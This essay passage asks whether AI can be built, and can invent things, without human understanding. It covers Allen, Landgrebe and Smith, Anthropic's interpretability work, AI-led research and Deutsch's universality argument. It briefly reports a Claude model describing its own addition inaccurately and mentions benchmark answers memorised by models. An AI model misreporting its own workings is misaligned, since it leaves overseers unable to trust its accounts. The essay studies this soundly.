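AI is itself a technology, so we can test the maker premise on it before it has invented anything. One example is its ability to write grammatical English. Linguists have worked on English grammar for centuries without producing a set of rules that picks out exactly the sentences native speakers accept, and the engineers who train language models don't supply one either. Yet the models write grammatical English nearly all the time. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), two of the firmest critics of human-level AI, count language models in *Why machines will still not rule the world* as usable partial models of language that get syntax mostly right.

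A defender of the premise could say that the understanding was in the data, since millions of people who knew English wrote the text and training only extracted what they knew. This is partly right, and it explains why the models can answer so many questions about cooking and contract law. But those writers had only an operational understanding of English. Most people can use "the" correctly without being able to state the rule. The engineers understood the training procedure and the writers could use the language, but neither group could have explained how a string of multiplications puts "the" in the right place. If the engineers brought that ability about, the maker premise is false for it.

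Most people would readily accept that we can train a network to use grammar without first working out what grammar is. The more interesting claim is that intelligence is too intricate to produce this way.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later an institute for brain research, made that claim in 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster hardware would not be enough. Someone would also have to write the software, which would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

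Allen and Greaves thought the science would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own task, so researchers learn little about one by studying another. A wiring diagram of the brain wouldn't be enough either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared it to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which isn't enough to simulate flight because it doesn't show how the parts work together.

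The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon objected within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that people could scan a brain in enough detail, run the result on a computer, and have a working mind that they understood no better than their own. He thought scanners would eventually capture both a brain's structure and how it changes over time. His logic is sound, but the practical evidence so far supports Allen. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and they still can't reliably use it to predict the worm's behaviour.

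The reply that has held up better concerns building from scratch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, answer the question *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don’t even understand intelligence?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the field achieved its recent feats by gradient descent, which doesn't require people to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. They accept that understanding may help in practice, but deny that it is required.

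This refutes the general principle, because human beings are a counterexample, but it gives much less support to the prediction that gradient descent will reach superhuman intelligence. Natural selection had more than three billion years and trials across the whole planet. Gradient descent makes far better use of each trial, but it needs something to score, and the best material so far has been text by people who were already intelligent. Nobody has a comparable supply of text by superhuman writers. Engineers can get around this where a computer can check the answer, as with programs and proofs, but it isn't clear that they can elsewhere.

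Allen died in 2018, shortly before language models became good. If he and Greaves were wrong, they were wrong about how AI would advance. In 2011 they could point out that AI programs did well only at isolated tasks, such as the quiz show that IBM's Watson had won that year. A single language model now holds conversations, writes software and explains jokes, and the theory of the brain contributed very little to it. But their forecast was about 2045. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them granting that a singularity might one day occur, but expecting it to be "a very long time coming", which may still be true. Though they weren't discussing trained networks, the complexity brake may also have been a good description of the work of explaining one after it has been built.

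### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They go much further than Allen. An AI as intelligent as a person is mathematically impossible, according to Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and they think the same of a machine as generally clever as a crow. The second edition of 2025 keeps the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

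1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean a system, such as the weather, that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states. In an earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith said that a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather.

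Landgrebe and Smith know that training produces models nobody designed, but they hold that those models will be inadequate too. Their argument is distinct from the maker premise, and the reply from Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute it.

Their formal reason is that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, since ½(1.5) + ½(0.6) = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round. If each gambler starts with £100, the average holding after 100 rounds is about £13,000, and the typical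 holding is about 52p.

Training lowers a network's average loss over past examples. This guarantees good results on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith say that this condition never holds for human life, because people keep doing new things in new circumstances.

They're right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't prove a trained network will fail on new cases. How well it copes with them has to be tested. Peters's gamble also counts against their argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet a schoolchild can model it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, so their argument has to rest on the complexity of those systems. Their comparison with the weather is then awkward for them. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of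 weather records without giving it the equations of the atmosphere, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. (The records were partly the product of a physical model, so the physics was not wholly absent.) GraphCast is certainly a partial emulation, but it is a useful one. A partial emulation of a mind might be useful too, and it might be as dangerous as a person.

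The first premise is the weakest. An engineer who wants a machine to write software does not need to predict what any particular brain would write. Landgrebe and Smith point out that simulating one brain exactly would require knowing the state of some 10²⁶ particles, but nobody trained a language model by simulating a brain. They also consider and reject other routes to human-level AI in their book, but that rejection is hard to defend given their own account of the brain. They are materialists who hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics and still responds well to situations it was not prepared for, so some physical systems can do this. They need to show that no trained network can come close, and how close a network comes is a matter of degree.

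In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith discuss the tests that AI companies use to advertise progress. A well-known one, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well models fix real faults in published software, and leading systems reached about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. An audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed found that 59.4 per cent were materially flawed, and that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to doubt the scores. Memorisation is a good reason, but the flaws are not obviously one, because many of the faulty tests rejected correct answers, which makes a score too low. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder replacement, meant to limit memorisation, when it was released in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that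 some of the drop reflects the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI reported 55.6 per cent on the replacement before the end of that year.

To their credit, they say that flawed tests can't prove their thesis. They also describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. A sceptic who accepts this can still argue that the models will break down over long stretches of unfamiliar work, and that no existing test rules this out. That is a serious empirical claim, but it is much weaker than saying that human-level AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, which the abilities of 2026 systems have made hard to believe.

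### Looking inside

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network. Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn how little AI companies understand of their own products, and that they are right to be. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is doubtful, because people used aspirin and ether long before they understood how the drugs worked, although drugs don't make decisions unsupervised, as AI systems might. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but feared that very powerful systems might arrive first.

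He reported that researchers at Anthropic had identified more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one mid-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

A month earlier, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the rough size of the total and, in parallel, works out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Nobody at Anthropic had designed this method. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. So a network's own account of its workings can be wrong, and researchers have to check it against the numbers inside the network.

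Lindsey's group said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

The most ambitious study since then is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), also from Anthropic. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, is about which of the brain's many processes people are aware of. In this theory, most processes, such as keeping one's balance, run separately, but a few enter a shared workspace, where a person can report them and reason with them. The researchers looked for something in Claude that does a similar job.

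A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds, for every token, a list of numbers called an activation. The researchers asked how a slight change in an activation would alter the words the model might produce, at that point or later on. That is a slope again, like the ones in gradient descent, except that it belongs to an activation instead of a weight. They averaged these slopes over a thousand passages of text, so as to find what an activation generally disposes the model to say, whatever the context:

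*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

Here *h*ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and *h*final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*ℓ and feeding the result into the model's usual final step, which turns activations into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of words. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of slopes.

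Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows *spider* in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that stood for *spider* with an equal amount of *ant*. The model then answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions of this kind. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in the small model Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that *spider* wasn't just another representation of the answer "8". The researchers' predictions came true more often than not, which amounts to explanatory understanding of this kind of answer.

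Other experiments showed the limits of this explanation. When the model had read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped *Spanish* for *French*, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, evidently relying on something the swap didn't affect. In another test, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-lens words at each point, over a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, the model's score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether sentences were grammatical.

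The concepts that the J-lens picks out never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but that figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's behaviour the method explains. In one test on 90 questions, the researchers split their measurement of each hidden concept into a small part that the J-lens captured and a much larger part that it didn't. Swapping the small part changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the large part. The small part therefore matters a great deal for this sort of reasoning, but the rest also has some effect and probably includes information about grammar.

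The paper describes several limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to slip a model instructions inside a document) shows up as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so *spider*, *legs* and *eight* could appear together for many reasons. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. They find almost nothing in the first third of the layers and don't know whether this reflects the model or a fault in the lens. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the concepts the lens reveals.

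Anthropic invited outsiders to respond and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the swaps an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscience". They also listed differences between Claude and the brain. One they gave is that activity in a brain's workspace sustains itself by looping back, which has little counterpart in Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a smaller reproduction.

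Nanda was convinced that the method finds a kind of working memory, and wants to use it to audit Google's models. He expects it to be good for suggesting hypotheses, but he doesn't expect it to flag everything important and thinks it will raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing technique is reliable enough to help in every investigation. He gave this assessment in the summer of 2026, and Amodei's target was 2027. Nanda's team had already scaled back its goals. In December 2025 it wrote that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, towards methods it could test on practical problems.

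### Temporary or lasting?

The owners of a trained network can read every weight, run the same input a thousand times, and change one number to see what happens, so nothing in it is hidden the way the timing effect in Thompson's circuit was. Neuroscientists want that kind of access to a brain but don't have it. Researchers have thoroughly explained some small networks. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues showed that a network that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours did so by turning the numbers into rotations and combining them with identities from school trigonometry. They had not expected that method, but once they found it, they could test and follow it.

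Language models are harder to understand than the network that added on a clock face because they do an enormous number of things, many of them unrelated, while that network did only one. A single model has learned the capital of Mongolia, the past tense of "sing" and the side effects of aspirin. A complete account of its weights would presumably have to cover everything it has learned, and there is no reason to expect it to be short. The models also keep changing. Gurnee's group worked mostly on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about nine months before the paper came out, and newer models were already in use by then.

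Particular behaviours of trained networks seem likely to be opaque only temporarily. Researchers can now sometimes find out why a model gave a certain answer, which they could not do in 2020, and their methods are coming to need less data. Nanda found that ten short passages were enough to build a working J-lens. A whole network will probably stay opaque for longer, at least to any one person and while companies replace their models as often as they do now. That would make trained networks impossible to understand in practice, but there is little evidence that they are impossible to understand in principle. Researchers have met many readings that they couldn't interpret, but they have also repeatedly found that a part of a network they had been unable to read was doing something quite simple, such as counting the characters in a line of text to determine when to start a new one.

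## When an AI system is the inventor

In the searches and training runs described so far, people fixed the goal and the method, and the computer ran the trials. Researchers now also give a trained network an open problem and some tools, such as a place to write and run programs, and let it decide what to try. If the AI system produces something useful, it has some claim to be the inventor. It is harder to say whether the system understands what it invented, and philosophers and scientists disagree about how anyone could tell.

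### Tools and makers

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) distinguishes AI as an algorithmic tool from AI as a semi-autonomous research assistant. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counts as a tool because people chose the problem, the architecture and the training goal. A research assistant gets an open problem, restates it, and works towards a solution with little guidance. In one example, a Claude model solved in a few hours a combinatorics problem that had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for several weeks.

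A genetic algorithm is not an agent, because it has no aims or expectations, but a language model working on a research problem is harder to classify. It can write a plan, predict a test's result, and change the plan if the prediction is wrong. Some people will say that it only behaves as if it had expectations. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition of an agent, which requires some autonomy and an ability to interact and adapt, but not intentions or free will. Jeannot's research assistants are agents by that definition.

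Patent law doesn't settle whether an AI system can invent something. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that only a person can be an inventor under British law, but it didn't decide whether a machine had in fact devised the food container and flashing light in the patent application. Whether or not an AI counts as a maker, the maker premise fails to rule out the forecast.

### Instrument, muse, agent

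Mario Krenn, whose group searched for the gravitational wave detector designs, asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them find new ideas. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) uses their accounts to distinguish three roles that an AI can play.

An AI system used as a "computational microscope" lets people see something they can't yet observe in experiments. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed previously unknown functions of the sugars attached to it, and biologists worked out what the findings meant.

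An AI system acting as a "resource of inspiration", or muse, finds a surprising result for people to explain. Researchers computing the structure of ammonia under high pressure had reason to expect densely packed NH₃ molecules. They instead found a stable structure of alternating NH₂ and NH₄ layers, in which half of the molecules had each lost a hydrogen nucleus to a molecule in the other half. Chemists recognised this process from acids and bases, and could then look for it in other substances without running a simulation.

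As an "agent of understanding", the AI would do the last step itself, by generalising from what it found and applying the idea to new cases. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in the literature or in their survey.

An AI could make something important without playing any of these roles, which concern what it contributes to understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine a computer that finds the best battery material yet. The material could transform the industry, but they wouldn't count finding it as understanding unless chemists could use the principle behind it elsewhere without more computing.

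### Teaching as the test

Krenn and colleagues give two conditions for recognising an AI as an agent of understanding. An AI has gained scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context, which is de Regt's criterion applied to a machine. It has also gained understanding if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

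One proposed test of scientific understanding involves a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then examines the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better across a range of contexts, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding.

A textbook can also bring a student to understand something, and nobody thinks the textbook understands it. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the related possibility that an AI might give people new understanding without having any of its own. The referee rules out the textbook because it can't answer questions.

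It would be easy to object that the test excludes, by definition, anything that a machine understands and no human could. As stated, it doesn't. Write *T* for "the machine can teach it to a human expert" and *U* for "the machine understands it". The condition about teaching says

*T* → *U*

so a machine that can teach its discovery understands it. A machine that can't teach it may or may not understand it. But Krenn and colleagues then add that "If a machine truly understands something, it will be able to explain it", and that they believe this should always be possible, even for ideas far beyond what experts now know. That is the converse:

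*U* → *T*

With this addition, if Ann is an expert and could never learn to understand a pump, no machine would count as understanding it either, because none could teach her. Krenn and colleagues expect better ways for people and computers to communicate, but they don't argue that these would always be enough. Such a pump could still exist and pump water. The addition changes only whether the machine counts as understanding it.

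Krenn has since become less confident. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, argue that people look for simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and that an advanced system with different resources could develop scientific models "beyond our capabilities". They report that after half a year of analysis, Krenn and his co-workers could not understand the overall idea behind the detector designs. This account is more pessimistic than the published explanations of three of the designs suggest. They also admit that the teaching test can't be scaled up, presumably because every trial needs two people.

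Their remedy is a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, set exercises and keep track of what its students had grasped. They point out that people learn from one another by talking, without looking at one another's neurons. A model can give a false account of its own workings, which is one worry about this remedy, but a machine could be wrong about how it found a device and still explain the device correctly. Claude, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, which is a good explanation of addition even though Claude had done the sum another way. People could check a machine's explanation of a device by changing the device and seeing whether it behaved as the machine had predicted.

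The one real attempt at this kind of teaching has been in chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activations for concepts that seemed new to human chess, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. After trying positions that illustrated a concept and studying the moves AlphaZero preferred, all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

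This is encouraging for Krenn's original view, but the researchers had kept only concepts that looked teachable, so the result doesn't show how many can't be taught. The grandmasters also saw moves without reasons, so they may have picked up a feel for the positions without being able to say why the moves were good. Jeannot uses chess to make the opposite point, that even the best players can't always explain an engine's choice, and fears the same may happen with scientific theories. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* similarly concedes that AI systems may someday represent aspects of nature that people cannot. Many buyers of technology want accurate predictions even if no one understands them, and the paper adds that such predictions might be fine for engineering, though not for basic science.

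### Performance as the test

Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt himself, find three faults in the teaching test. A good teacher fails if the student is slow. A teacher and a student who are wrong in the same way will pass, because the referee can't tell their explanations apart. The phrase "a range of contexts" is so vague that different referees could reach different verdicts.

They prefer to examine the machine as one would examine a student, on the view that understanding is an ability and comes in degrees. Neither a feeling of insight nor a humanlike brain is required. An agent understands a phenomenon better the more fully it can do three things, and each has its own kind of question:

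| What the agent can do | Kind of question | An example about refrigerators |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the phenomenon | What? | What is the pressure in the cold pipe? |
| Explain it | Why? | Why is the coil at the back hot? |
| Say how it would differ in other circumstances | What if? | What would happen if the valve were twice as wide? |

Barman and colleagues test a teacher's understanding separately from its teaching. The teacher's own exam measures its understanding. The student takes one exam before the lessons and another afterward, with different questions on the same material, and the rise in the student's score measures the teaching. A machine could therefore score very highly on its own exam while its students learned nothing, so under this test it could understand something that no human does.

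They also suggest a way to test whether an AI understands something that people don't. Scientists would write down what-if questions that nobody can yet answer, collect an AI's answers, and check them against the results of later experiments.

One difficulty is that they expect anyone who can answer the what-if questions to be able to answer the why-questions too. A simulator seems to be a counterexample, since it can calculate what a change would do without giving reasons. De Regt's criterion excludes simulators by ruling out exact calculation. Krenn and Champion concede that this criterion is hard to apply to an AI, and the obvious reason is that everything a neural network does is calculation. According to Middlebrooks in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, de Regt was still exploring a common measure of understanding for people and machines in late 2025.

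People can mark a what-if answer by changing the device and watching what happens, but they can mark an explanation only if they can follow it. If a machine's explanation were beyond every human, the exam could show that the machine's predictions were right, but nobody could tell whether its explanation was any good. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues for similar reasons that scientists must keep the ability to explain claims and, where necessary, reject them. Until someone can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable, people who understand the claims must check them.

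On either test, today's language models probably have some understanding of ordinary technology. They can explain why a refrigerator's coil is hot and what would happen if it were blocked. That doesn't show that they would understand a device they invented if it resembled nothing in their training text.

### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch would instead judge a system by whether it can create explanations. His 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can do so. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that a thinker makes guesses, criticises them, and revises its aims along the way. AI programmers had been doing the reverse. Chess programs improved from 1948 onwards because programmers found ways to confine the search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. A thinking machine could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting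 position, or invent a different game. Deutsch wrote that programs to date "have no idea what they are doing or why".

Some of this is dated. He said that no AI of the time could imitate unfamiliar, complex behaviour, as early humans did when they learned to make fire by guessing what each action was for. AI systems can now read a description of an unfamiliar experiment, write the programs for it, and explain what each step is for. His point about aims is less dated, because companies still train models towards scores. But an inventor doesn't have to choose the problem. An engineer whose employer asks for a cheaper valve is still the inventor of the valve she comes up with.

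It is also hard to know what would change Deutsch's mind. He doubts that any test could detect thinking, and expects that people will know a thinking machine when they see one. Even if he is right about present systems, that should not reassure someone worried by the forecast. If an AI found a weapon without creating an explanation of it, as natural selection produced the eye without one, nobody would understand the weapon at first. Deutsch is optimistic because he separately claims that people could go on to find the explanation.

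### How much AI systems were inventing in 2026

Much of the evidence concerns AI itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" refers to a level that Anthropic labels AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may have been generous, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The increase is probably too large to be explained by generous ratings alone.

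An outside review followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main finding, reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use in research, but called that share very uncertain. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training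 a model on its own. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

The two accounts may be compatible. Claude could lead a quarter of the work, measured in tasks or hours, while people made the few decisions that the rest of the work depended on.

Other scientists also seem to bring mostly their own ideas to Claude. Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by task. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2 per cent of sessions in Claude and 2.1 per cent in Claude Code, its programming tool, though researchers spend about 7.1 per cent of their working time on them. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 and 48.1 per cent, respectively. These are shares of sessions, however, and a single session could supply the idea behind a year's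 work.

The training procedure is the part of AI that engineers still understand, and they could lose that understanding if AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. Engineers could inspect a procedure that Claude had designed, as they can any program, but someone would have to find the time to study it.

### Sharing the credit

When people and an AI system work on the same problem, it can be hard to say which of them made the discovery. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A university group then objects that it had been studying the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

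If the enzymes evolved, as most enzymes did, nobody in this dispute invented them. A natural enzyme becomes a technology when someone puts it to use, as biologists did in 2012 when they turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. So even if the model deserved all the credit, it would have discovered the enzymes but not yet invented a technology.

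How much credit the model deserves depends on who supplied the idea, the test and the explanation. If the group is right, people had already chosen the biological system and knew a good deal about it, so the idea of studying it did not come from the model. Establishing what an enzyme does takes laboratory work, which a language model can suggest and interpret but can't carry out by itself. The model may have worked out how the findings fitted together before the group did, or it may have restated more neatly what the group had told it. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart allows that the one who understands may be a person, an AI, or a team that includes both. If the model added anything of substance, it is natural to credit a team here.

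A case like this would give the forecast little support whichever side was right, because biologists who have worked on a system for years are well placed to understand whatever the model added. The model may only have reached a result sooner than they would have.

It might still be possible to settle who deserves credit. The company could give a fresh copy of the same model everything that was public at the time, but not what the university group had shared, and see whether it found the enzyme system again. This test isn't possible when two human scientists dispute who thought of something, because nobody can make one of them forget a conversation and try again.

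## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Krenn's group wrote in 2022 that a machine which truly understands something should always be able to explain it. This is true only if human experts can learn to understand anything a machine can, which David Deutsch believes and several well-known philosophers deny. If Deutsch is right, people could understand every device an AI might invent, given enough time and help. Otherwise, there may be some future device that humans can never understand.

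### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The answer runs roughly as follows:

1. The world is explicable, meaning that whatever happens regularly in nature has an explanation.
2. If some other mind could understand things that people can't, its advantage would lie either in speed and memory or in an ability of a different kind.
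3. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
4. No mind has an explanatory ability of a different kind, because people are already universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.
5. So nothing explicable is beyond people.

The physicist Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today, found Deutsch's conclusions often sweeping. But the first step of his argument is plausible for devices. A refrigerator that cools every day is a regularity, and it would be very odd if nothing explained it.

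The third step relies on a result about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, *U*, can do the work of all the others if someone first writes a description of the other machine on its tape. For every machine *M* and input *x*,

*U*(⟨*M*⟩, *x*) = *M*(*x*)

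where ⟨*M*⟩ is the description of *M*. This is why one computer can run a spreadsheet in the morning and play chess in the afternoon. A simple pocket calculator isn't universal, and it would never play chess however much memory its owner added.

A person with enough paper can follow the rules of a Turing machine. In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea to physics, arguing that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. With such a computer, a person could work out what any device would do, and even simulate the brain of the superhuman engineer who designed it.

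Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI that runs on a computer has the same limitation, so this result gives it no advantage over people.

### Running a program without understanding it

A person can simulate a process without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he produces excellent answers by following the rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding a word. Somebody could likewise translate a letter into Welsh by doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand, which would take many thousands of years, and still not know any Welsh at the end.

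Deutsch wouldn't dispute this, since he doesn't think a laptop is a universal explainer, even though it is a universal computer. So Turing's result supports only the third step, and the fourth needs its own argument.

Deutsch's argument for it is that believing in things only superhumans could explain is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Once we allow such an imaginary realm, he says, we might as well have kept the Greek myths. This is unconvincing, because prime numbers aren't supernatural even though no dog will ever understand them. Deutsch treats "no human can explain it" as if it meant "nobody can explain it", but, as in the example of Ann's pump, something that some agent can explain may not be something that any human can.

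Deutsch would answer that dogs cannot explain anything at all, so there is no scale with dogs at the bottom, people in the middle and superhumans at the top. He thinks the ability to explain arrived all at once, as universality did in computers. Later in the book he more cautiously allows that intermediate levels are conceivable, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that there are none. So the fourth step is a conjecture. That wouldn't trouble Deutsch, who thinks all knowledge is conjecture, but it matters to anyone who takes the argument as reassurance about future weapons.

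The conjecture has a good record, since people have explained starlight, heredity and much else that once looked hopeless. But the record can't include anything people failed to notice, just as a dog isn't puzzled by prime numbers because it is unaware of them. This is less of a worry for technology than for truths in general, because people would notice a working device even if nobody could explain it, as they noticed in 1846 that ether worked as an anesthetic.

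Another objection is that brains are finite, while Turing's machine has as much tape as it needs. Deutsch can reply that people can always get more paper. The objector may then say that any resulting understanding belongs to the person and the paper together, not to the person alone.

How much this matters depends on what the tool does. A mathematician who writes down an intermediate result later reads it and reasons from it, so she thinks through every line of the proof, though never all at once. The man in Searle's room only handles symbols he doesn't understand. A climate scientist with a computer model is in between, as Adhikari's team was with its simulator. She can't do the calculation herself, but by running the model with and without sea ice, she can learn to predict roughly what it will do next time.

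If the tool is an AI that does the explaining itself, it isn't reassuring that the person and the tool understand the device together. Ann and her machine understood the pump together in that sense from the beginning, even though Ann herself did not understand it.

Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, welcomed "externalized deductions", which computers carry out without the limits of human short-term memory. He could do so because he thought the purpose of science was to predict experience, not to know the universe. For Deutsch, giving up on explanation would mean giving up on science. It would also mean accepting what Hawking and his co-authors feared.

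### The case for a ceiling

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) surveys a group of thinkers known as the new mysterians, who hold that some natural facts will always be beyond human understanding. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that people have cognitive limits, since the brain is a biological organ like any other. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection tends not to produce abilities that aren't needed, and our ancestors didn't need to understand the whole universe to have children. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that any finite mind, evolved or not, would have limits, because its structure must restrict what it can represent. If so, an AI would have a ceiling too, though perhaps a different one.

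Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. They argue that large brains use so much energy that they would not have evolved unless they could make sense of the world. I don't think either inference settles the matter. Hunting and gathering required people to understand animals, weather and one another, which doesn't show whether they can understand a quantum computer. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, likewise objects that people often jump from the fact that biology constrains science to the unwarranted conclusion that it puts parts of the world beyond our understanding.

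Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", offers the most developed account. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp that property or theory. Closure is relative to a kind of mind, so something can be closed to us and still be perfectly natural. McGinn thinks this is our situation with consciousness. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. He calls this method "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM, and thinks nobody will ever use it to explain how a brain produces experiences.

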